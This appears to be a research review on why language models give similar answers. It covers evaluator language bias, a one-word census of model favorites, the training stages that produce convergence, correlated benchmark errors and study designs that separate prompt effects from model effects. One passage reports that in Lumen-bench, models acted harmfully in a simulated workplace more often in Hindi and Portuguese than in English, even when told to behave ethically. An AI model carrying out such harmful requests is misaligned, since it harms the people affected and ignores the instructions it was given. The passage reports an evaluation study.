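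Part of this pattern could come from how the materials were translated. The prompted judges received their scoring guide in the language they were judging, so its translation may have affected their scores. The reward models showed a similar bias without a scoring guide, so the guide can't be the whole explanation. Professional translation might also have improved some of the weaker English answers, which would raise scores in the other languages relative to English, but this would not so easily explain why Hindi scored higher than French.

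Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain about a text. Scores did rise with uncertainty, but the language still helped predict the score after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

Researchers usually check an evaluator by testing whether it prefers the better of two answers. This doesn't reveal the bias, because both answers are normally in the same language. If the evaluator adds half a point to everything in Hindi, that doesn't change which of two Hindi answers it prefers. One reward model picked the better answer in 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs. But with the same cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

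Comparing judges with people can expose a habit the judges share, but the results can be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. The ratings from judges and reward models matched the human averages less closely when the researchers kept only answers of similar quality, which they interpret as poor calibration. But removing the best and worst answers would lower the correlation for almost any imperfect judge, because it leaves less variation to predict.

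In *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini made the final decision about whether 30 models had carried out harmful requests in a simulated workplace. Across 607 cases, o4-mini and two judges from other companies agreed strongly (kappa of 0.78), but the researchers state that such agreement "does not exclude correlated errors". They also replayed the models' actions in a simulated organization to see what had changed, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

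When instructed to behave ethically, models acted harmfully more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. If o4-mini, which judged the actions, were more lenient in Hindi, as the evaluators in Zhou and colleagues' study were, it would have missed some harmful actions, and the true gap between Hindi and English would be larger. But judging whether an action is harmful is a different task from rating an answer, so the leniency may not carry over. The researchers checked o4-mini against human labels for 83 cases, all in Portuguese, so they didn't test whether it was equally strict in Hindi.

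## Agreement that comes from training

Better baselines remove some of the apparent agreement between models, but a good deal remains, most clearly in Parikh's one-word census, which needs no similarity score or judge. The census gave 105 models 96 prompts without a system prompt. One was the tree question, another was "Pick a word", and the rest named categories such as deserts or virtues. A program cut every reply down to a single word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches.

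In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the replies. Sahara accounted for 99 percent of the deserts, hammer for 95 percent of the tools and rose for 92 percent of the flowers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 percent of replies. Replies varied widely for virtues, where honesty led with 23 percent. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

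Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were, using a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal of an answer = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' replies match it, and 3 bits if an eighth do. A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Average scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers matched no other model's answer.

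### Without the one-word instruction

The instruction to answer in one word could have caused the agreement, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first answer in each reply. Oak's share was 94 percent with the instruction and 95 percent without it. The shares for apple and blue also hardly changed, while rose fell from 93 to 85 percent. Among painters, Picasso led with 59 percent when the instruction was included, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common answer without it, probably because Picasso is the more natural answer when only one word is allowed.

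The models' rankings by how unusual their answers were changed more than the favorite answers did. Models that gave unusual answers in one version tended to do so in the other, but the rank correlation was only 0.58. The group's preference for oak therefore doesn't depend on the one-word format, but a claim that one model is more original than another partly does. Both versions asked the model to "name a tree", so the check covers only one part of how the answers were elicited.

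That design also includes whether the model reasons before it answers. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 of the models, and 22 of them gave less conventional answers with it off. Their average surprisal was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 bits with it.

### People, word frequency and related models

The research on American students, in which 31 percent put oak first, covered 20 of the census categories. In 18 of those, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers. The most common answer averaged 69 percent among models and 36 percent among students. Models also rarely gave some answers that were common among students. Fourteen percent of the students put orange first among fruits, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model replies.

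The exceptions were occupations, where the difference was tiny, and countries. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 replies. As this result shows, American undergraduates from around 2004 are a narrow group, and a more varied one would probably have agreed less. The comparison is still good evidence that the models are doing more than giving the obvious answer, because if their favorites were simply obvious, the students should have agreed about as often.

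Word frequency doesn't explain the pattern well. Within a category, models tended to give common words more often, but the favorite answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th of the 122 words that models picked freely. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favorite would have averaged 12 percent instead of the actual 63 percent. Training text could still explain the pattern, because a word can be rare overall and still be what writers usually put after "my favorite word is".

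Agreement on rarer answers is a clearer sign of training. All the models received the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why some pairs share more unusual answers than others. Parikh looked for each model's closest match on answers other than the group's most common one. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match came from the same family. About 43 would be expected from how often each model gives less common answers and how obscure those answers are. No single pair stood out after adjusting for these factors, so the evidence supports a general resemblance within families, not a link between any two particular models.

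### Which stage of training produces it

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when the agreement appears. The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. Preference training follows, using pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Parikh gave the census to the successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, and compared them with the 105 models:

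| Stage | Surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the group's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% |
| Preference training | 2.18 | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% |

The biggest change came with supervised fine-tuning, as it did in two smaller series of models, partly because a base model often doesn't answer the question. To measure the base models' preferences anyway, Parikh took about six of the group's top answers in each category and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. That answer was the group's favorite in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that percentage, so the preference for oak over maple was mostly there already, and fine-tuning made the model answer accordingly.

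In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They first gave the 100 requests from the Hivemind study to four series of open models and sampled 50 answers per request at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's answers to the same request already had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.81. Later stages raised this only to between 0.81 and 0.84. These scores include the similarity that any two answers to one request would have, but the stages can still be compared because the requests were the same.

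They then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors that showed the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that models usually choose for them. The fine-tuned model still had clear favorites for most topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, so the model may have picked up some of Claude's style from them, but it can't have learned the river image from them.

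Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor used the image that the model already favored, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common image, the figure was only 1 to 12 percent. The model did not adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up contradicts the claim that it can't introduce convergence, because the model learned the sandwich after five to seven copies of the same example. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that existing preferences are much easier to strengthen than new ones are to add. The experiment also used fewer than a thousand ordinary examples, whereas commercial developers may use millions and could repeat an idea many times without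 noticing.

"Serendipity" may be an example of agreement that comes from training. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, the base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but the fine-tuned version gave it in 27 of 198. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. Later training reduced its share of answers to 2 percent, so each stage can change how often a model gives a particular word.

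Post-training can also spread answers out. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but V3.2 scored 3.23 bits and V3-0324 only 1.61. Much of the difference came from how widely V3.2's answers varied. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, V3.2 scored 2.03 and V3-0324 scored 1.48.

### Why "prompt or model" is a false choice

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models that had not been fine-tuned. They had Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama's metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, as a chat assistant might, Llama compared time to a river 87 percent of the time. In all three models, this opening produced the most uniform metaphors of the prompts tested.

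Some of the increase may be due to layout, because the plain prompt often produced sentences in which the researchers' program couldn't easily find the image. Base models may also have seen assistants' conversations in their training text, so they don't perfectly represent a model before it learns to be an assistant. But the favorites were clearly available before the researchers did any post-training.

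Even when each model converged on one metaphor, the models did not always agree with each other. With the same opening, OLMo and Qwen mostly called time a thief, not a river. For nostalgia, one model favored a time machine, another a blanket and the third a ghost. But all three settled on a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language.

These results show that such answers depend on both the prompt and the model. Three extra words and a greeting changed Llama's answers from a mix of metaphors to rivers, while OLMo answered the same prompt with thieves. Training gives a model a set of probabilities for every possible context, and the prompt determines which set applies. Models agree when training has made the same answer likely in that context for all of them.

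The choice of examples had a similar effect. Fortier and colleagues put three metaphors on other topics in the prompt and counted how often the model compared time to a river or a thief:

| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-known metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| One well-known, one less common, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Three less common metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |

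None of the examples mentioned rivers or thieves. Well-known metaphors seem to have led the model to give a cliché, and it gave the one it had learned. In another test, examples about tides, storms and droughts shifted the most common answers for several topics toward natural images such as mist, seeds and fog.

Asking models for something different can lead them to agree on another common answer. Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and they gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked for any fruit. But durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers. Models that avoided the usual answer to an ordinary prompt also tended to agree on a second choice. For condiments, 91 percent of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

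Many models can share a prompt-by-item effect only because their training has taught them to react to that prompt in the same way, so a calculation that attributes a large share of agreement to the prompt is compatible with a great deal of shared training. It does rule out claims that ignore the prompt. For example, "Most models say oak when asked for a tree" describes a trained tendency quite accurately, but "Models have no imagination" needs evidence from prompts that ask for imagination.

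### Shared wrong answers

Favorites have no right answer, so researchers can't use them to tell whether models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked for shared mistakes in three datasets. The first is the Hugging Face results described earlier, which cover 349 models and 12,032 questions. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The third contains 20 models' ratings of how well the applicant's resume fitted the job in 1,800 resume-job pairs.

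The paper also estimated that, on Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair of models' rate of matching errors, and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Two models of average accuracy from different companies still had a predicted match rate of about 40 percent on Hugging Face and 60 percent on HELM, so a shared company or architecture explains little of the excess over chance.

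Agreement between models on a wrong answer is more informative than agreement on a right one, but it has at least three possible sources: a tempting wrong option, a faulty answer key and shared training.

Good test writers make wrong options tempting on purpose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models with students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the wrong option that students most often chose. *DialToM* (2026), a test of understanding people's states of mind in dialogue, found that people's errors cluster too. On a scale where 0 means everyone who missed a question chose the same wrong option and 1 means an even spread, the average was 0.083, while random choices would average at least 0.4. The participants didn't share a training corpus the way language models do, so the options themselves must explain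 much of their agreement.

The second source is a faulty answer key, which marks correct answers wrong and so counts them as shared errors. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, checked a few models' wrong answers by hand and found that the key could miss valid alternatives. There were too many different wrong answers (18,866) to check them all, so the paper reviewed those that had occurred at least six times and rescored every model with an expanded key. Answers that many models repeat are a sensible place to look, because the best models will tend to give a correct answer even when the key omits it.

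Faulty keys could also help explain another result in *Correlated Errors*, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted match rate on HELM was about 13.5 points higher. *Correlated Errors* suggests that models may be converging as they improve. But suppose that 4 of 100 questions have the wrong key, that every model knows the true answers to those four, and that errors on the other 96 are independent and random. Two models that each miss half of the 96 will both be wrong on 24 of them and match on 8, so with the four faulty questions their match rate is 12 out of 28, or 43 percent. For two models that each miss only a tenth, the same calculation gives 87 percent, because they make so few real mistakes that the faulty questions account for most of the answers on which both are marked wrong.

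The resume data have a related problem, because a model's error there is its rating minus a person's rating, so any mistake by the person enters every model's error. The errors of two typical models correlated at about 0.65. If the person's mistakes varied as much as each model's own, two models with unrelated mistakes would still have errors that correlated at 0.5.

### A permutation test on GPQA

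In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions from GPQA. A shared preference for certain option letters could make wrong answers match, so Ding used a permutation test. For the questions that both models missed, the test keeps each model's list of chosen letters but shuffles which letter goes with which question. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how often the models would match if only their letter preferences mattered.

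| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected after shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The match rates for the two smaller Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, are clearly above the shuffled rates. Two of the shuffled rates are below one-third, the rate expected from random choices among wrong options, perhaps because shuffling can assign a model the letter of a correct answer. The Haiku and Sonnet results would still be significant compared with one-third.

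The test can rule out a habit of choosing certain letters as the cause of agreement, but not tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key. Shuffling breaks every link between an answer and the content of its question, so anything in the question that draws both models to the same answer counts as excess agreement. Ding acknowledges that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong key. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, and on one of those, all four chose D when the key was B. Each pair of models had only 12 to 15 shared errors, so a few such questions would make a large difference.

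### A baseline from the other models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of tempting options. They gave ten benchmarks to 38 models, with five attempts at each question. To judge whether two of the models matched unusually often, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question pulls wrong answers toward one option. The expected rate for a pair is:

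expected = (p₁ × p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁ × p₂) × h

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often two wrong answers from the other models match. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The researchers then rescale the observed rate in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

excess agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If both models are wrong 40 percent of the time and h is 0.6, the expected rate is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. An observed rate of 0.15 would then give an excess of zero, however tempting the options were. A faulty key would also produce no excess, because the other 36 models would be marked against the same key.

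The baseline can hide agreement that comes from shared training. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the same websites, the formula subtracts it. The measure can therefore detect only what two models have in common beyond what they share with the rest of the group.

The other weakness has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that two models miss questions independently, but both tend to miss the hard ones. Suppose that half the questions are so easy that nobody misses them and each model misses 80 percent of the other half, independently. Their error rates are still 40 percent and the expected rate is still 0.15. But both are now wrong in two-thirds of the cases where either is, so the observed rate is 0.4 and the excess is 0.29, even though the models have no special connection. Tieman and Markou note that their measure mixes failing together with choosing the same wrong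 answer, so an average excess agreement above zero is little evidence about training.

Their comparison between pairs is more useful because every pair faced the same questions. They used file compression to measure how differently two models write, based on answers to the open-ended Hivemind requests. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing each one alone. The researchers also compressed versions with the characters shuffled and subtracted the part of the result that these versions could account for, which leaves mainly the patterns that depend on order.

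Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. Excess agreement averaged 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 in the group with the least similar. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared training is the most natural explanation for why models that write alike about unrelated topics also make the same mistakes on tests, since the test questions can't easily explain it. However, a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained.

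### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, report one of the highest rates of matching errors. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to shared misconceptions, often caused by a tempting option.

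The right baseline for the 87 percent depends on how they calculated it. Two models that guess among three wrong options match 33 percent of the time. But if the figure is the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option, the baseline is higher, because some option always comes out ahead. It is 67 percent when two models are wrong and 49 percent when ten are. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, has the same problem. It compares a share of just over 50 percent in Amharic with a baseline of 33 percent, but with about ten wrong models per question, guessing alone could produce that share. Eighty-seven percent is too high to be guessing on most questions, but the true excess over chance may be smaller than it looks.

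Some of the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly were flawed. Two referred to a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two others, the right answer was an option such as "none of the above", which models tended to avoid. But ten questions can't explain most of the errors, since the models were divided on 205 of the 305. All the models also answered under the same template, which told them to act as an expert in Colombian law and to give a reason for rejecting each option. Nobody tested other templates, so the effect of this one is unknown.

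Manrique and colleagues also argue that majority voting doesn't help, because the vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 75 percent, so the models' mistakes must have been partly independent. They contrast the vote with the 98.4 percent of questions that at least one model got right, and take the higher figure as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

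### Questions about things that don't exist

Questions about invented concepts have no true answer that could explain why models agree. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. Other models then tried to answer them. One question was which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". The 8,840 questions covered 17 subjects, and the researchers shuffled the options.

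The models picked the marked option in 54 percent of the questions they agreed to answer, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. In a second version, the model writing the question first composed a textbook paragraph about the invented concept and based the question on it. The answering model never saw the paragraph, but the rate rose to 86 percent. The 2024 abstract calls this "remarkable success". The journal version, *Shared Imagination* (2025), changes the phrase to "remarkable consistency", which fits better because questions about an invented concept have no correct answers.

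Models may agree because they invent things in similar ways, or because the questions give away the intended answer. For most of the models, the marked option in the paragraph-based questions was the longest of the four more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would not reach 86 percent, and neither would choosing the option that a model finds most probable as a free-standing answer. Three of the researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models, but they also scored higher on the paragraph-based ones, without knowing which those were. The wording therefore probably contains clues, even if people can use only some of them.

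The ability to use the clues seems to come from the first stage of training. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the versions that follow instructions, while most models from before ChatGPT scored near chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the newer models' training text. The older models may also have been bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind, which would lower their scores regardless of their imagination.

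Questions about stories gave models less to reason from than questions about textbook concepts. In one, models had to say what message was hidden in a locket that a character found in a basement, and the options were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and an apology. On story questions, models chose the writer's answer 54 percent of the time when the writer had not composed a story first, and 58 percent when it had. For textbook concepts, writing a paragraph first had raised the rate by 32 points, so much of that increase probably came from the way models write textbook questions. The 54 percent is harder to attribute to careful wording, which makes it better evidence that models trained by different companies have learned to expect the same things.

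## Study designs that separate the prompt from the models

Invented questions have no correct answer, so correctness can't explain why models agree on them. Other designs rule out other explanations, but none rules out all of them. A researcher who suspects that the prompt is causing the agreement will usually start by changing the prompt.

### More prompts, and more people to write them

A crossed design with many prompts gives the three correlations described earlier, which show how much of the agreement depends on one wording. It can rule out a single odd phrase as the cause of the result, but it can't detect the effect of anything all the prompts share, such as an answer scale or a language.

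The design also needs enough models if the claim is about how they differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed models with four benchmarks and four scaffolds, which are the instructions and software around a model. It calculated a generalizability coefficient, which is 1 if the differences between models hold up fully when the benchmarks and scaffolds change and 0 if they don't hold up at all. With only five models, the estimate was so unstable that it was compatible with almost any conclusion about them. It was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. Dropping one benchmark raised it to 0.58, and restoring data that the researchers had excluded lowered it to 0.

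Prompts written by one person will probably share that person's habits. *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* shows how much this can matter in experiments on people. Fifteen research teams independently designed studies of the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition. More than 15,000 participants were then randomly assigned to one version of each study. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even the narrowest range of estimates ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The pooled results still supported two of the hypotheses.

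Several teams could each write prompts to measure the same trait, working from a description of it without seeing the other teams' prompts. If the models agreed under every team's prompts, it would be hard to attribute that agreement to one author's phrasing. However, researchers from the same field may all choose a five-point scale, and teams that ask the same chatbot to draft their prompts are not really independent.

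### Two ways to spend 2,400 calls

More prompts need not cost more. Suppose a researcher can afford 2,400 calls to language models and wants to estimate how original their ideas are on average. One plan uses 24 models, one prompt and 100 runs of each combination. The other uses 12 models, 20 prompts and 10 runs. The variance formula from earlier and Haase and colleagues' shares for originality give:

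| Source of variance | 24 models, 1 prompt, 100 runs | 12 models, 20 prompts, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40.94 / 24 = 1.71 | 40.94 / 12 = 3.41 |
| Prompts | 36.43 / 1 = 36.43 | 36.43 / 20 = 1.82 |
| Model × prompt | 12.07 / 24 = 0.50 | 12.07 / 240 = 0.05 |
| Repeated answers | 10.56 / 2,400 = 0.004 | 10.56 / 2,400 = 0.004 |
| Variance of the average | 38.6 | 5.3 |

The figures are percentages of the variance of a single answer. The second plan has half as many models, but its standard error is about 2.7 times smaller. With 24 models, 50 prompts and two runs, the variance would fall further, to about 2.4%. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the noise in the answers, though Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs for studying rare, exceptionally original responses.

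This arithmetic treats the prompts and models as random samples from larger populations. If the researcher cares only about these 20 prompts, the prompt term disappears. If the prompts are all paraphrases of one plain request, 36.43 is much too high, because Haase and colleagues' minor variations scored about the same as their baseline. Related models also provide less information than the formula assumes.

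Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating the stimuli in a study as if they were the only ones that mattered. Haase and colleagues apply the idea to studies that take a single answer per prompt. By their own figures, using a single prompt is a much bigger problem than taking a single answer. With 24 models, one prompt and one run, the repeated-answer term is 0.44, while the prompt term is still 36.43.

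### A second method with a different format and scorer

Agreement that holds across 20 prompts may still come from the answer format or the scoring, so the next step is to measure the same trait with a different format and different scoring. A researcher who has asked models to rate their support for libraries from 1 to 10 could also ask them to write a budget for a small town, and have people record how much of it goes to libraries. If the models agree on both tasks, the rating scale can't explain the agreement. This follows Campbell and Fiske's advice to make methods as independent as possible.

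Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion even when the answers stay the same. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small language models judge medical chatbots' answers to questions written in different styles. According to OLMo's judgments, a chatbot recommended seeing a doctor more often when the question had little detail than when it was detailed, while Qwen's judgments showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant. The judges had received identical instructions, but their agreement was low (average kappa 0.118).

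Results depend on the scoring guide as well as the judge. For the same MT-Bench questions, *Ask Which, Not How Good* compared a generic guide with the benchmark's own guide, scale and reference answers. Using the benchmark's materials raised the share of variance due to the systems from 4.8 to 8.4 percent and cut the number of judges needed for a reliable comparison from 18 to 3.

A second scorer is less independent if it is also a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model's labels to check conclusions based on embeddings, but warn that models tend to prefer text like their own. They recommend first collecting human judgments of similarity, then testing which automatic measure matches them best. Even a perfect scorer wouldn't establish what a disagreement between methods means, because a budget and a rating may reflect different attitudes.

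### Removing the content or the true answer

A control prompt keeps the template but removes the content of interest. "Should the government fund libraries?" could become "Should the government fund blickets?", where "blickets" is a made-up word. If models say yes equally often to both, a habit of saying yes is enough to explain their agreement about libraries. If they are divided about blickets, the mention of libraries must contribute to that agreement.

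*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) recommends a similar control for probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers can build a probe for whether a model thinks it is being tested by comparing its activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The paper recommends scoring a content-free direction in the same way, because a high score for the real probe means little if the content-free direction scores just as high.

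Controls that use meaningless words can miss prompt effects that vary by item. An instruction to be cautious might lower a model's support for nuclear power but not change its answers about a meaningless word. The model may also refuse to answer because the word is meaningless.

Invented questions rule out truth and faulty answer keys as explanations, but refusals are a problem for them too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. On average, six models treated the concepts as real 33.4 percent of the time when asked what they meant, but only 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether they existed. Overall rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3. Any measure of agreement that leaves out refusals will therefore give some models much more weight than others.

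In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou and colleagues counted matches only among answered questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 44 percent of the questions that models made up directly and 87 percent of those based on an invented paragraph. The order of the options also carried clues, because when the researchers kept the order in which the model wrote them instead of shuffling them, match rates generally rose, by as much as 10 points when a model answered its own questions. Having people write the questions would remove the influence of a model's writing habits, but people's wording can also hint at an answer.

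### Human answers to the same prompt

Giving the same prompt to people shows how strongly the question and its wording influence anyone who reads them. If people agree as much as the models do, the agreement doesn't need an explanation specific to models. For a fair comparison, each person and each model should contribute one answer.

Parikh did this for 14 categories in the one-word census, using each model's most frequent answer. The top answer received 75 percent of the models' votes on average, compared with 34 percent of people's. The effective number of answers (the number of equally common answers that would give the same variety) was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The models' answers were much less varied than people's, but 92 percent of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

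Nakayashiki and Watanabe object to giving people the model's prompt. They argue that instructions make people more alike, so comparing models with an instructed group understates how unusual the models are. They instead use 2,523 sets of highlights that readers made on 120 web documents for their own purposes, on a platform that hides other people's highlights by default.

The researchers compared these selections with those of 18 models. The share of selected sentences in common exceeded what sentence position and length predict by 0.093 for the median pair of models and by 0.040 for two readers. Ten pairs of older sentence-selection algorithms agreed no more than expected by chance, so following a systematic procedure is not enough to produce the models' agreement.

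GPT-5.4 kept 91 percent of its agreement with itself when the instruction was reworded, but a model kept only 39 percent when the goal changed from choosing important sentences to predicting what a reader would highlight. Some of that drop may reflect poorer selections, because the sentences chosen under the new goal matched real readers' highlights less well. Still, all the models in the main comparison had the same goal, while the readers may have had many different ones. Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their design can't remove this difference, so the gap between 0.093 and 0.040 may partly come from the shared task.

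The gap also depends on how they cut the selections to equal length. They kept each model's top-ranked sentences but a random subset of each reader's highlights, because readers don't rank what they highlight. Cutting the models' selections at random too lowered agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from 0.203 to 0.122, still about three times the agreement among readers.

People given the same instruction as the models are the better comparison for separating the effect of the prompt from that of the models. Uninstructed people are better for testing whether models' choices are narrower than those people make in ordinary life. A study that includes both instructed and uninstructed people could also measure how much the instruction increases agreement among people.

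### Crowdworkers who use language models

Answers written by humans are becoming harder to collect. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks). Of those 100, 44 had seen signs that workers were using language models. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers rely on models to produce text, and a study in which 34 percent of participants on one platform admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

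This contamination makes people's answers look more like models' answers. Suppose 40 percent of people would compare time to a river, while models do so 90 percent of the time. If a third of the workers paste in a model's answer, the apparent human figure rises to about 57 percent, and the measured gap shrinks from 50 points to about 33.

Removing suspicious answers can cause the opposite error. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed the problem, 43 percent counted overly fluent or generic writing as a sign of it, and 32 percent counted high similarity between workers' answers. More than half of the 44 excluded suspect responses. If researchers remove answers because they are generic or alike, the remaining sample will make human answers look more varied than they are. Evidence of how the worker produced the text, such as a record of typing or a supervised session, is a safer basis for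 exclusion because it doesn't depend on what the answer says.

Older data, such as the student word lists that Parikh used, avoid the problem, but researchers can't choose the prompt that produced them.

A model may also have written the prompts that people receive. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write their paraphrases, and wording that comes naturally to a model may favor the answers models usually give. Other prompts suit models but not people. All of Haase and colleagues' prompts asked for JSON, a data format that few people would write by hand. Removing that request for people would make their task more natural, but people and models would then receive different prompts.

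### Training checkpoints and model families

Researchers can also hold the prompt constant and vary the training instead, by comparing successive checkpoints of one model. If the model starts to agree with others between two checkpoints, the prompt alone can't explain the change. In Parikh's test of Tülu 3 8B, the share of answers matching the group's favorite rose from 5 to 22 percent with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 18 percent by the end of training.

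In practice, the prompt often changes too. Parikh gave base models plain text to complete but put the same questions to later versions as chat messages. Some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning could therefore come from the chat format. Testing every version in both formats would help, although each may do badly in the format it isn't normally used with.

Running a model locally can also change its answers. The finished version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning averaged 3.57 bits of surprisal on Parikh's own system and 1.90 through an online service, and its top answer matched between the two in only 58 of 96 categories. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore safest when every checkpoint runs on the same system. Most commercial developers don't publish checkpoints, so evidence about their models is indirect.

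Leaving out one model family at a time tests whether a large group of related models determines a result. Parikh rescored each model after removing the rest of its family from the comparison group, and the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.993. The largest changes were among the 16 GPT models, where GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th to 17th. This is strong evidence that model families did not determine the ranking, but it doesn't test the prompt's effect. Removing the one-word instruction changed the ranking much more.

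Different model families may also have learned from the same text, which is one possible reason that models from different companies shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Nakayashiki and Watanabe planned to include OLMo 3, whose training text is public, but couldn't find a service that ran it. They therefore can't show that the agreement would persist if the training text were different.

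Model family is not a consistent guide to independence either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the difference between same-family and different-family judges varied by dataset. The errors of two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### How to read the patterns

Three of these checks together narrow down the explanation for a result:

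| What happens to the agreement | Most natural reading | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It vanishes with a new prompt | The first prompt produced it | The new prompt may ask a different question |
| It survives new wording but not a new format | The answer format or scoring produced it | The new format may measure something else, or measure the trait badly |
| It survives both and matches agreement among people | The question leads people and models to the same answer | Some of the "human" answers may come from models |
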